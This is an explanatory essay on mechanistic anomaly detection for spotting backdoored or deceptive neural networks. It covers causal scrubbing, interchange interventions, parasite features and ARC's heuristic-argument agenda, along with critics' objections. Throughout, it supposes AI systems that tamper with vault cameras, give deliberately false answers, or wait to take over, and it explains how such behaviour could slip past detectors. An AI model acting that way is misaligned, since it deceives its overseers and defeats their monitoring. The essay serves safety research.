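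Normal inputs have gaps too, so the detector needs to compare an input's gap with the gaps on trusted inputs. When it scores a trusted input, it shouldn't use that input as its own replacement, because that would make the gap too small. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples such a comparison requires. With 1,049 independent samples, one can be 95 percent confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. For 99.9 percent confidence that the sample's 99.95th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99.9th percentile, the number rises to 31,236.

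### Values that no trusted input has

The scrubbed output is undefined when no trusted input gives a node the same interpreted value as the test input does. For example, suppose the explanation of an addition model includes a node for the exact sum, and the test input has a larger sum than any trusted input. There is then no trusted activation to substitute at that node, even if the model is still adding in the usual way.

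A detector could accept the nearest available sum, or use a coarser explanation, such as one that represents each digit separately. Both make a match easier to find but weaken the test. As the explanation gets more detailed, the share of inputs that have a match falls from all of them to hardly any.

Not every missing value is harmless, though. If the explanation of the wing-and-trigger model had a separate node for the trigger, t, then t would always be 0 on the trusted set, no trusted input would match a triggered picture, and the detector couldn't compute a gap for exactly the inputs it should catch. The system that waits for day 50 has the same problem if its explanation includes a node for whether the day has come. A missing value should therefore count as a separate result, neither normal nor anomalous, that somebody has to investigate.

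### Keeping the test input's own activations

There is little direct evidence on whether any of this works as an anomaly detector. In 2024 Erik Jenner and his collaborators called methods inspired by causal scrubbing or causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, "natural candidates" for the task, but listed them as something to explore. More recent detectors mostly work differently. Keenan and colleagues, for example, measure how far the outputs on two inputs depend on the same parameters, rather than swapping activations.

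The closest experiment has a different goal. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They assumed that a model that reliably solves a task uses a systematic method. If that method stops working on a new input, the answer is less likely to be right.

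Their best technique, counterfactual simulation, reverses the direction of the swap. The researchers first find the part of the model's activations that carries a key value, such as whether the answer is the first or the second name in a sentence. They copy it from the test input into runs on several verified inputs, which the model is known to answer correctly, and leave the rest of those runs unchanged. The score is how reliably the copied value produces the output it should.

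On the wing-and-trigger model, this score flags the same inputs as the gap. Copying h1 = 0 from a triggered picture into trusted runs gives output 0, but the model's real output on that picture is 1. Copying h1 = 1 from the doubly caused input gives 1, which matches the real output, so the score still misses that case.

Huang and colleagues tested counterfactual simulation on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They also tested it after changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency in a question about prices. On the task of finding who receives something, counterfactual simulation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.999, and 0.997 when the names came from another language. The AUROC for the model's own confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.767. In the price task with a new currency, a probe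 that had scored 0.955 on familiar questions dropped to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 altered settings.

The technique did less well where the explanation was poor. The researchers knew little about any mechanism shared by the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from law to algebra. On the unaltered questions the technique scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 scored by the model's own confidence. Some early-layer activations strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. An anomaly detector that monitors such a component would miss errors that arise later in the computation.

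These results are encouraging for per-input tests, particularly because counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, and an anomaly detector has no examples of anomalies to work from. It does need an extra run of the model for every verified input it uses. But an error isn't the same as an anomaly, because a model can make a mistake through its normal mechanism and a backdoor can produce a correct answer.

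Copying the test input's activation means the detector doesn't have to find a trusted input with a matching value. But the detector can miss an anomalous mechanism that acts through a component in the explanation. Suppose a trigger sets h1 itself to 1, as if there were a wing. Copying h1 into trusted runs then gives 1, the same as the real output, so the detector doesn't flag the input. The gap would catch this trigger. The picture has no wing, so the detector would use a trusted activation for "no wing", and the scrubbed output would be 0.

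The gap works for this only because somebody outside the model knows that there is no wing. In Christiano's vault example, the corresponding value is whether the diamond is really there, which the owner is trying to find out. She would have to read it from the model's activations, so tampering that changes those activations could fool her too. This seems to me the most serious limit on using the per-input gap to define the normal mechanism.

 

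### Predicting normal behavior with a simpler network

Another way to get an expected output is to remove parts of the network until what remains is much simpler but still predicts the original's good performance on normal inputs. The detector then flags a new input if the original does well on it even though the simplified version predicts poor performance.

Removing h3 from the wing-and-trigger model leaves f = h1, which matches the original model on every trusted input and differs by 1 on the triggered input. The two models agree on the doubly caused input, so simplification, like the gap, fails to flag it.

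The approach works only if simplification removes the anomalous mechanism. That is easy when the mechanism has its own component, as with h3. ARC describes a harder case, in which a model predicts videos accurately during training because it concludes that it must do so to survive, and later gives deliberately false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviors use the same parts of the model, including its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan. Removing those parts would ruin the model's normal performance, but keeping them may leave it able to give the false answers.

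Some normal behavior can't be simplified either. If a model has memorized thousands of unrelated facts, a much smaller network can't reproduce them all, and each fact it misses may cause a false alarm. A larger network causes fewer false alarms but is more likely to include the anomalous mechanism, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the size.

The simpler network can also be separate from the original. In distillation, developers train a small network to imitate a large one, and a detector could flag inputs on which the two disagree. But the small network may work completely differently, so a disagreement shows only that the output was unexpected. When the two agree, the small network also gives no indication of which component to scramble.

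Anyone who trusts the small network this much could use its answers instead, which would take less compute and provide an answer for every input. People keep the large network because its answers are better, but on hard inputs this is also why the two networks disagree. A detector based on distillation would then reject many of the answers that made the large network worth running.

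## Wrong explanations that pass the tests

The per-input gap relies on an explanation that did well under causal scrubbing on the trusted set, but a false explanation can do well too. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a member of the Redwood team recommended thinking of scrubbing as a way to work out one strong prediction from an explanation. False explanations sometimes make true predictions. If a detector relies on a false explanation, an output can fit that explanation without coming from the model's normal mechanism.

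### False explanations that causal scrubbing accepts

The easiest way to pass is to claim that everything in the input matters. In the model that checks whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, component A registers only whether the first number is greater than 3. Suppose a false explanation is that A, B and C each carry all three numbers, and D works out the answer from A's copy. Scrubbing may then swap their activations only between inputs with the same three numbers, so A, B and C always run on the same input and the score is 100 percent. A detector based on this explanation would be useless but not misleading, because hardly any new input would have a match in the trusted set and the detector would keep reporting missing values.

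Features that always occur together cause a more serious problem. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal in the data. Only x1 affects the output, but an explanation in which x2 determines the output is still valid under a standard definition. This explanation also passes causal scrubbing, because any two inputs with the same x2 also have the same x1. The mistake shows up only on an input such as (0, 1), where the explanation predicts the wrong output.

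One reader replied that the explanation should explicitly include the condition x1 = x2. The post's author agreed that this would be enough for correct predictions, but not for a good account of the mechanism. The condition is more useful to a detector than to someone trying to understand the model, because the detector can flag any input that violates it. In Christiano's vault, the diamond and its picture always agree on the trusted set, so the owner can't tell from that data which of them the model tracks. She wants to know about cases where they disagree, but she still needs a way to notice them.

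Scrubbing can also improve a model by disrupting a harmful component. Suppose half of all pictures show an airplane. A classifier recognizes the wings, but a second component suppresses the answer when the airplane is in snow, which happens in a fifth of the airplane pictures, so the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of all pictures. If the explanation includes only the wings, scrubbing gives the second component its activation from a random picture. That component is active on only 10 percent of all pictures, so it now suppresses the answer in 10 percent of airplane pictures instead of 20. The error rate drops to 5 percent of all pictures, and the explanation's score rises above 100 percent.

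Noise can also let a wrong explanation pass. Redwood Research points out that scrubbing shrinks a random error if a researcher splits it into two terms and draws each from a different input. Say a model outputs the correct value plus noise with variance 1, so its mean squared error is 1. Half of the noise has variance 1/4, and the sum of two independent halves has variance 1/2, so scrubbing cuts the error in half. This reduction can hide a false claim elsewhere in the explanation. Suppose the correct value includes a feature with variance 1/4 that the explanation ignores. Replacing this feature at random adds 1/2 to the error, because the real value and its replacement contribute 1/4 each. The total error is 1 again, so the explanation gets a perfect score.

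An explanation can supply knowledge that the model lacks. In another of Redwood's examples, the model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and gets 0. The two modes are equally common, and the model averages 0.25 points.

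According to the false explanation, the output represents the model's guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Half the time, scrubbing therefore replaces a hard input with an easy one for which the model's guess matches the hard input's correct answer. Hard inputs now average 5 points and easy ones 0.25, giving an overall average of about 2.6, ten times the model's real performance. A detector is unlikely to be misled by this particular explanation, because applying it to a new hard input requires knowing the correct answer.

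Researchers can also redraw the model's graph, which lets more wrong explanations pass. They could, for example, replace the model with a lookup table of its outputs or, if the model makes no mistakes, replace its loss with the constant 0. Redwood acknowledges this and says it designed the method to check explanations, not to ensure that they describe mechanisms.

A less obvious rewrite could seriously impair a detector. In the wing-and-trigger model, replacing h1 with a component that is 1 if there is a wing or a trigger leaves every output unchanged. On the trusted set, which contains no triggers, this component always represents the wing. But anyone who uses it to check new pictures for wings will get "yes" for every picture with a trigger.

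### Tests on programs with known mechanisms

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small hand-built programs for which the researchers knew the right explanation. The first program adds four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tried 24 explanations, one for each possible order, and resampled 10,000 times.

On this task, causal scrubbing ranked the explanations as it should. The correct explanation had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits made no difference because their sum stays the same. The other explanations had higher errors, which rose with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. If the program first adds digits one and two but the explanation pairs digits one and three, scrubbing preserves a sum the program never computes and scrambles one it uses.

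Causal scrubbing could not detect a wrong formula that gave the right answer for every input used. A second program answers a yes-or-no question about two numbers from 1 to 9. The researchers described it with a different formula that gives the same answers on these numbers, and the scrubbed error was 0, compared with 0.49 for random answers. One commenter noticed that the researchers' formula is correct only if both numbers have the same sign, so an input with one negative number could expose the difference.

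Similarly, if an explanation treats sorting a list as a single node, scrubbing can't distinguish quicksort from mergesort. It can if the explanation breaks the sorting into steps. According to the post, an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

An explanation that predicts the wrong outputs also passed scrubbing. The task was to say whether two bits differ. The program always returned the first bit, but the explanation claimed that it returned the second. The average error was 0.50 for the program, 0.51 after scrubbing and 0.50 for random answers. As with the model that was always 2 too high, the mistakes cancel only in the average. On every input, the program's error and the scrubbed error differ by 1/2.

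### Changing the explanation's values, or checking every step

Causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to determine which swaps to make. An interchange intervention also runs the explanation as an algorithm, makes the same swap in the model and the algorithm, and compares their outputs.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The paper's algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". For square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches. If the network's result for the second pair is copied from this run into the first, the output should change to "true", and it does.

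Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand to follow the algorithm, so it scores 100 percent. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, but more than half a million ways to choose a main input and a separate source input for each of the two results.

This test rejects the claim that A, B and C each carry all three numbers. If we run the model on (1, 2, 7) with A's activation from (1, 6, 7), the explanation predicts "true", because A's copy contains a 6. The model still outputs "false", because A depends only on the first number, which is 1 in both cases.

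Early versions of the test changed one node at a time, which isn't enough. Suppose five components each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the model outputs the majority answer. A false explanation claims that two of them check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is "yes" if at least four checks succeed. A single swap can't reveal the mistake, because changing one vote never changes the output, either in the model or in the explanation. Causal scrubbing reveals it by swapping all five. If the data are 1, 7 and 18, the share of "yes" outputs falls from 16/48 to 11/48.

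Both methods test an explanation only against the model's final output. If a model always gives the same output, any explanation with that output passes, even one full of invented circuits. Locally consistent abstractions avoid this by checking every step. They use a translation, τ, that turns a component's activations into the value the explanation assigns to that component. For each node, translating the activations and then taking a step in the explanation must give the same result as taking the step in the model and then translating. The translation must leave the final output unchanged, since otherwise it could turn every output into the same value and make any explanation fit. An invented circuit fails because no activations carry the values it is supposed to compute.

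However, checking each step separately can miss a second copy of a circuit. Suppose a model averages the results of two identical circuits, but the explanation mentions only one. The two results always agree on real inputs, so the step from the mentioned circuit to the output looks correct. The other two methods reveal the omission, because changing one copy's result moves the output only halfway.

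| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component carries the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Invented circuits before a constant output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| One of two identical circuits | Rejects | Rejects | Usually accepts |
| Errors that cancel on average | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The missing copy matters to someone who wants to understand the model. But a detector that repeats the step-by-step check on each test input can usually ignore it, along with components that cancel and components that never varied in the trusted set. The check for day 50 never varied there, so local consistency lets an explanation treat it as a constant.

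### Fitting any algorithm to any network

So far, each variable in an explanation had its own component, but in a large network a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. One or more of these coordinates should carry the variable. Researchers swap those coordinates between inputs and convert the result back into activations.

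Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer retains all the information about the input, and that at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order to pair with the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions the activations identify the input, so the map can in effect look up the algorithm's output after a swap and choose activations that produce it, performing computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

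Sutter and colleagues found that a map could pass the test even when the network couldn't solve the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of identifying who receives something. Their maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely.

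Sutter and colleagues also cite a result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that one network can match many different algorithms. So a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm or rule out other algorithms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm also doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A detector needs that location to read a variable from the model's activations.

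Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that false matches can occur even when only linear maps are allowed. This restriction is the obvious response to false matches, and it had some support in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly.

Suppose a language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we then add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing, so it can't affect the output. We can choose a coordinate that runs diagonally between this neuron and the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Copying this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes both the neuron and the activations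 along the verb direction. The second change can turn "is" into "are", which makes it look as if the model picks the verb by gender.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that such a feature exists for linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the model never connects the two directions. They proved a similar result under stricter conditions for rotations, a narrower class of maps.

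The researchers also found a wrong explanation in a case where a real mechanism seemed plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with about 99 percent accuracy, and it might do so by representing whether to carry a 1. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map found a coordinate that seemed to control the carry. Copying that coordinate from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model apparently doesn't need them to add. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

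This mistake would be dangerous in a detector. The coordinate does separate sums with a carry from sums without one, and changing it changes the answer. A detector that monitored it could therefore report that everything was normal while something went wrong in the part of the model that does the addition.

### Ruling out false explanations

Redwood Research suggests testing an explanation by letting an adversary add detail to it. The combined explanation allows only the swaps that both the original and the addition allow. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important.

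This works well on the examples above. In the hash task, the adversary can add the distinction between easy and hard mode, which forbids swaps between the two and brings the score back from 2.6 to 0.25. In the two-bit task, the adversary can forbid swaps between the two inputs whose second bit is 1 and allow the rest. The forbidden swaps were the ones that corrected the program's mistakes, so the error rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

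However, the adversary may want to redraw the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original explanation, and nobody knows how to combine the two. ARC worked on essentially this problem for a while without solving it. Redwood also doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, because the problem is probably NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for NP-hard problems.

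For detection, the best time to use an adversary is before any test input arrives. It could find the component that reacts to snow, for example, so that snowy airplanes wouldn't produce large gaps later. But each added detail makes it harder to find a matching trusted input. An adversary that has only trusted data also can't find the trigger component in the wing-and-trigger model, because that component is 0 on every trusted input and permitting or forbidding its swaps changes nothing. This is a serious omission in an account of how the model works, but it is acceptable for detection as long as the account fails when the trigger appears.

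Restricting the maps and rewrites helps more directly, because building a detector requires knowing which activations to read. The parasite features show that requiring the maps to be linear is not enough. In the experiments on who receives something, a flexible map failed on names it hadn't seen in training, so a developer could fit the map on one part of the trusted set and test it on another part with different content. A developer could also remove the supposed variable and check whether the model still works, which would have cast doubt on the false carry. In the vault example, there is only one diamond, so the explanation should trace all the camera pictures back to a single representation of it. A rewrite that gives each camera a separate copy would remove that constraint.

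Preferring simple explanations would rule out the invented circuits. Redwood tentatively suggests limiting how much an explanation may reduce the randomness of the swaps, which would also rule out the claim that everything matters. This limit suits a detector, because an explanation that permits many swaps leaves more trusted inputs for comparison. But simplicity doesn't help when x1 and x2 are always equal, because an explanation based on x1 is as simple as one based on x2. The detector must then either rely on a guess about which one the model uses, or keep both explanations and flag the inputs on which they disagree.

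## Searching over every explanation that fits the normal data

If several explanations fit the trusted set equally well, a detector can keep them all and flag any input on which at least one fails. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center proposed a systematic way to do this. The method starts with one explanation that lists many reasons for a behavior, then treats every large enough subset of those reasons as a possible explanation of the normal behavior.

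### The least-explained subset

A model may produce the same behavior for many different reasons. ARC imagines a thousand heuristics, each of which can keep a predicted picture unchanged from one frame to the next. A full explanation would include all of them. It might also include bad reasons such as sensor tampering, which can have a small probability under the trusted distribution even if no trusted input contains it.

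The developer doesn't need to know which reasons are bad. She only needs an upper limit, ε, on the share of the behavior that all the bad reasons together account for. The rule then works as follows:

1. Find an explanation of the behavior on the trusted set and split it into separate reasons.
2. Call a subset of these reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted set.
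3. When the model shows the same behavior on a new input, compute how much of the output each plausibly good subset explains.
4. Take the lowest of these values, and flag the input if it is close to zero.

The complete set of good reasons is always one of the plausibly good subsets. If an output comes entirely from a bad reason, the good reasons explain none of it, so the lowest value is 0 and the detector flags the input. The detector catches every such output as long as ε is an upper limit.

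For example, suppose a classifier answers "airplane" for exactly one reason per picture. Among the trusted pictures that get this answer, the reason is a wing with probability 0.60, a tail with probability 0.395 and a checkerboard with probability 0.005. The checkerboard pictures got into the trusted set by mistake.

| Subset of reasons | Share explained | Plausibly good at ε = 0.01 | Plausibly good at ε = 0.5 |
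|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, tail, checkerboard | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| Wing, tail | 0.995 | Yes | Yes |
| Wing, checkerboard | 0.605 | No | Yes |
| Wing | 0.600 | No | Yes |
| Tail, checkerboard | 0.400 | No | No |
| Tail | 0.395 | No | No |
| Checkerboard | 0.005 | No | No |

With ε = 0.01, both qualifying subsets contain the wing and the tail, so the detector accepts any picture whose answer comes from the wing or the tail. One subset leaves out the checkerboard, so it explains nothing about a checkerboard picture, and the detector flags that picture. With ε = 0.5, the wing qualifies on its own. It explains nothing about a tail picture, so the detector now flags tail pictures as well as checkerboard pictures, which together make up 40 percent of the trusted airplane answers.

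An ε that is too small causes the opposite mistake. With ε = 0.001, the wing and the tail together fall short of the required 0.999. Only the full set qualifies, so the detector accepts checkerboards.

When reasons never operate together, as in this example, the detector flags a reason exactly when its share of the behavior is at most ε. This frequency is the only information the detector has about whether the reason is harmful.

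If reasons can overlap, a picture might contain both a wing and a checkerboard. The wing alone would have been enough to produce the answer, so every subset that qualifies at ε = 0.01 explains the whole output, and the detector accepts the output. Like the per-input gap, the rule misses outputs with two causes, unless "explains" also means that the output depended on the reason.

### A billion equally common reasons

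The rule can raise false alarms even on inputs from the trusted distribution. This happens with Christiano's behavior that has a billion equally important factors, which might be types of object permanence, if ε is one in a billion. Suppose the diamond appears safe on a new input because of type 79,927,168. An explanation that omits this type still accounts for enough of the behavior, so the detector can't distinguish the input from sensor tampering. The same is true of every other type, so the detector would flag every input.

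Christiano suggests making ε smaller, which requires a trusted set with even less tampering. Alternatively, the developer could ask the AI system for plans that succeed for each normal reason about as often as that reason normally occurs. He considers this kind of false alarm mild and manageable. That seems right if there are far fewer than 1/ε reasons, because N disjoint reasons can cause false alarms on at most N × ε of the trusted behavior. For a thousand heuristics and an ε of one in a million, this is at most one in a thousand.

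How freely the detector can form subsets also matters. Christiano wants choosing a subset to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject each case separately. If "there is a wing" is a term, leaving it out means leaving it out for every picture, which loses the explanation for 60 percent of the behavior. A classifier could instead accept wings in every picture except the new one. The resulting subset would lose almost nothing on the trusted set but explain none of the new output, so the detector would flag the input whatever its mechanism. A classifier could just as easily be made to cover the new case, which is the danger Christiano mentions, so the result would no longer depend on how the model works.

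### Heuristic arguments

The rule needs an explanation that splits into terms. ARC prefers heuristic arguments, which are estimates that treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a correlation. Mathematicians use such arguments to predict that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They first treat the primality of n and n + 2 as independent, then correct for known connections, such as n + 2 being odd whenever n is. This isn't a proof, and a newly noticed correlation can change the estimate. ARC accepts this weakness because, as its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues, provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

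ARC's main example of a heuristic method is covariance propagation. It carries averages and covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together, through a computation one step at a time. Take three independent inputs x, y and z, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and let

u = x + y, v = x + z, f = u × v.

The means of u and v are both 2. If we assume that u and v are independent, the mean of their product is 2 × 2 = 4. But both contain x, so their covariance is the variance of x, which is 1. Adding it gives

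E[f] = E[u] × E[v] + Cov(u, v) = 4 + 1 = 5,

which is exactly right. In a neural network, the method repeats this kind of step at every layer, and the results are usually approximate. Cumulant propagation, a more general version, also keeps track of how three or more quantities vary together.

The covariance term provides the kind of reason the rule requires, which is that u and v tend to be high together because they share x. We can check whether this reason applies to a single input by splitting the product of their deviations from the mean, (u − 2)(v − 2), into the part that comes from x alone, (x − 1)², and the rest.

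| x | y | z | u | v | f | (u − 2)(v − 2) | Part from shared x | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In both rows, u and v are 4 and the output is 16. When x is 3, the usual reason explains why u and v are both high. When y and z are 3, u and v are both high by coincidence, which the usual reason doesn't explain at all.

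One of the toy problems Christiano proposed for testing detectors has this structure. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Normally, a moving pattern called a glider crosses one sensor and reaches another 200 steps later. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing.

Causal scrubbing would give the same averages for f. The product of u and v averages 4 if we take them from unrelated inputs, and 5 if we take them from inputs with the same x. Causal scrubbing and covariance propagation both remove the correlations that the explanation leaves out, but scrubbing gets its averages by running the model on many inputs, while covariance propagation calculates them from the model's weights and a description of the inputs.

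ARC considers this difference essential. According to Winer, a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. He illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and 520 score +1. Sampling puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts at 0, on the presumption that half the numbers score +1 and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 results therefore change only those numbers' contribution to the average, and the estimate becomes 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

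A model that behaves well on every sampled input may still behave badly on a rare one, which is a reason not to rely on samples. But a mechanistic estimate can also be very wrong if its presumptions are false. ARC tentatively believes that whenever this happens, some further argument would correct the estimate.

### A nonlinear form of attribution

An attribution is a number that measures how much one component contributed to an output. In the simplest case, the attributions add up to the output. The product of u and v is harder to divide between them, because part of it appears only when both differ from their averages at the same time. An explanation with a covariance term can count this joint part separately and trace it back to x.

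For this reason, ARC describes its plan as using explanations for "a nonlinear form of attribution". This connects the two families of definitions, because the detector needs an explanation of the normal behavior, as in causal scrubbing, and produces a breakdown of a single output, as in the attribution methods.

ARC also had an idea, based on covariance terms, for accepting harmless reasons that the trusted set lacks, such as a new way of stopping a thief. The idea is to explain why two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, agree. A plausibly good explanation must still account for 1 − ε of their agreement on the trusted set, but it must now also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the explanations that do both, the detector uses the one that explains the least of the agreement.

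If a new defense keeps the diamond safe, any explanation of the two readings must include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety. It must already include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the readings, or it would not fit the trusted set. Together these links explain the agreement, so the detector accepts the input.

An explanation has more freedom in how it treats tampering. It can include tampering's effects on the camera and on the plate, but leave out the covariance term for how tampering makes the two readings vary together. It then explains each reading but not why they agree, so the detector flags the input. The approach looked plausible to ARC for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but ARC mostly put it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

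### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on these plans at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He was very skeptical of them from the beginning and eventually left because of this. He set out his reasons in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

Matolcsi's most basic objection is that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But an explanation is useless for safety if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be accepted without explanation.

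At the time, ARC planned to give the search for explanations limited computing power and focus it on what mattered most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could specify what mattered. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity connects the two. A search that favored deeper explanations might use all its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model where deception could occur.

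Explanations that refer to goals can also fail to distinguish normal behavior from tampering. Such explanations are hard to avoid in a world full of people and AI systems. For example, we expect food on a shop's shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so a detector that accepted this explanation as the normal reason for the images would miss the tampering.

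Matolcsi also objected to anomaly detection itself. He expected constant false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. Like Filan, he thought that if ARC avoided these by defining the normal reason more broadly, the definition might also cover an AI that had always been waiting for its chance to take over. Such an AI might have taken small subversive actions on the trusted inputs. The bad reasons could then account for more than ε of the trusted behavior, and the rule's guarantee would no longer hold.

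ARC later hoped to recognize tampering by how easily it fails when parts of it are removed. If an AI tampers with two cameras and we delete half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If we delete half of an honest defense, the diamond may be gone, but the cameras will still agree. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls friends asking what would happen if the AI built a robot to do the tampering. ARC's answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but Matolcsi could never say what that meant. The test can also fail on an honest AI. If the AI is protecting all the cameras from a robber who is trying to tamper with them, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras unprotected. The cameras may then disagree, which makes the defense look like tampering.

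The least-explained rule works as it should in the example with the wing, the tail and the checkerboard, and Matolcsi's criticism doesn't show that the rule is wrong. The criticism does show that the example assumes a lot, because somebody has already divided the behavior into reasons and measured how common each one is. Matolcsi worried less about any single obstacle than about ARC having no idea what the algorithms for doing this would look like.

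### Replies from ARC

One reply to the first post, apparently from Mark Xu, compared the search for explanations with ordinary training. Training already determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from others, without anyone having to specify this. A search that made the same choices would treat "Obama follows Barack" as basic, but not "the model acts deceptively", because deception results from reasoning inside the model. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find a model that performs well, whereas the search would also have to explain scheming that didn't improve the model's performance.

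Another ARC researcher conceded more, saying that false alarms in anomaly detection and the problem of brute facts were among the objections that worried him most. He thought the best case for the research was that a well-developed theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something, with anomaly detection as a test case. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts.

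In a 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, ARC abandons part of the plan that Matolcsi criticized. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about the data. For example, an explanation of a chess program should let us calculate how much losing the queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search biased toward simple facts would not select it.

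The reply also drops the idea of choosing what to explain. ARC imagines an estimator G_m(X | π), which estimates a quantity X using an explanation π and an amount of computation m. For a model with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion parameters and would capture all the structure the model learned. π could leave out details that have no structure, because the estimator could compute them by increasing m.

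This specifies more clearly what needs explaining and makes failure easier to recognize. However, it requires far more than the original plan did, and it concerns finding explanations, not using them to detect anomalies. It does not address the objections about false alarms and tampering.

### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output is due to a particular explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months and saw finding explanations as the main technical risk.

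They were also hard to define. In 2024, ARC considered defining a good heuristic estimator as one whose errors average out to zero over a range of problems. It rejected this definition after running into obstacles even with small and simple sets of arguments.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a change to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation beats sampling by a large margin for wide networks with random weights. This is progress on estimating averages, but a network with random weights has not learned anything, so it has no normal mechanism for a detector to learn.

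In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of tiny test networks, would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Winer lists what ARC's plan requires and marks only anomaly detection as optional. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues still think it is possible.

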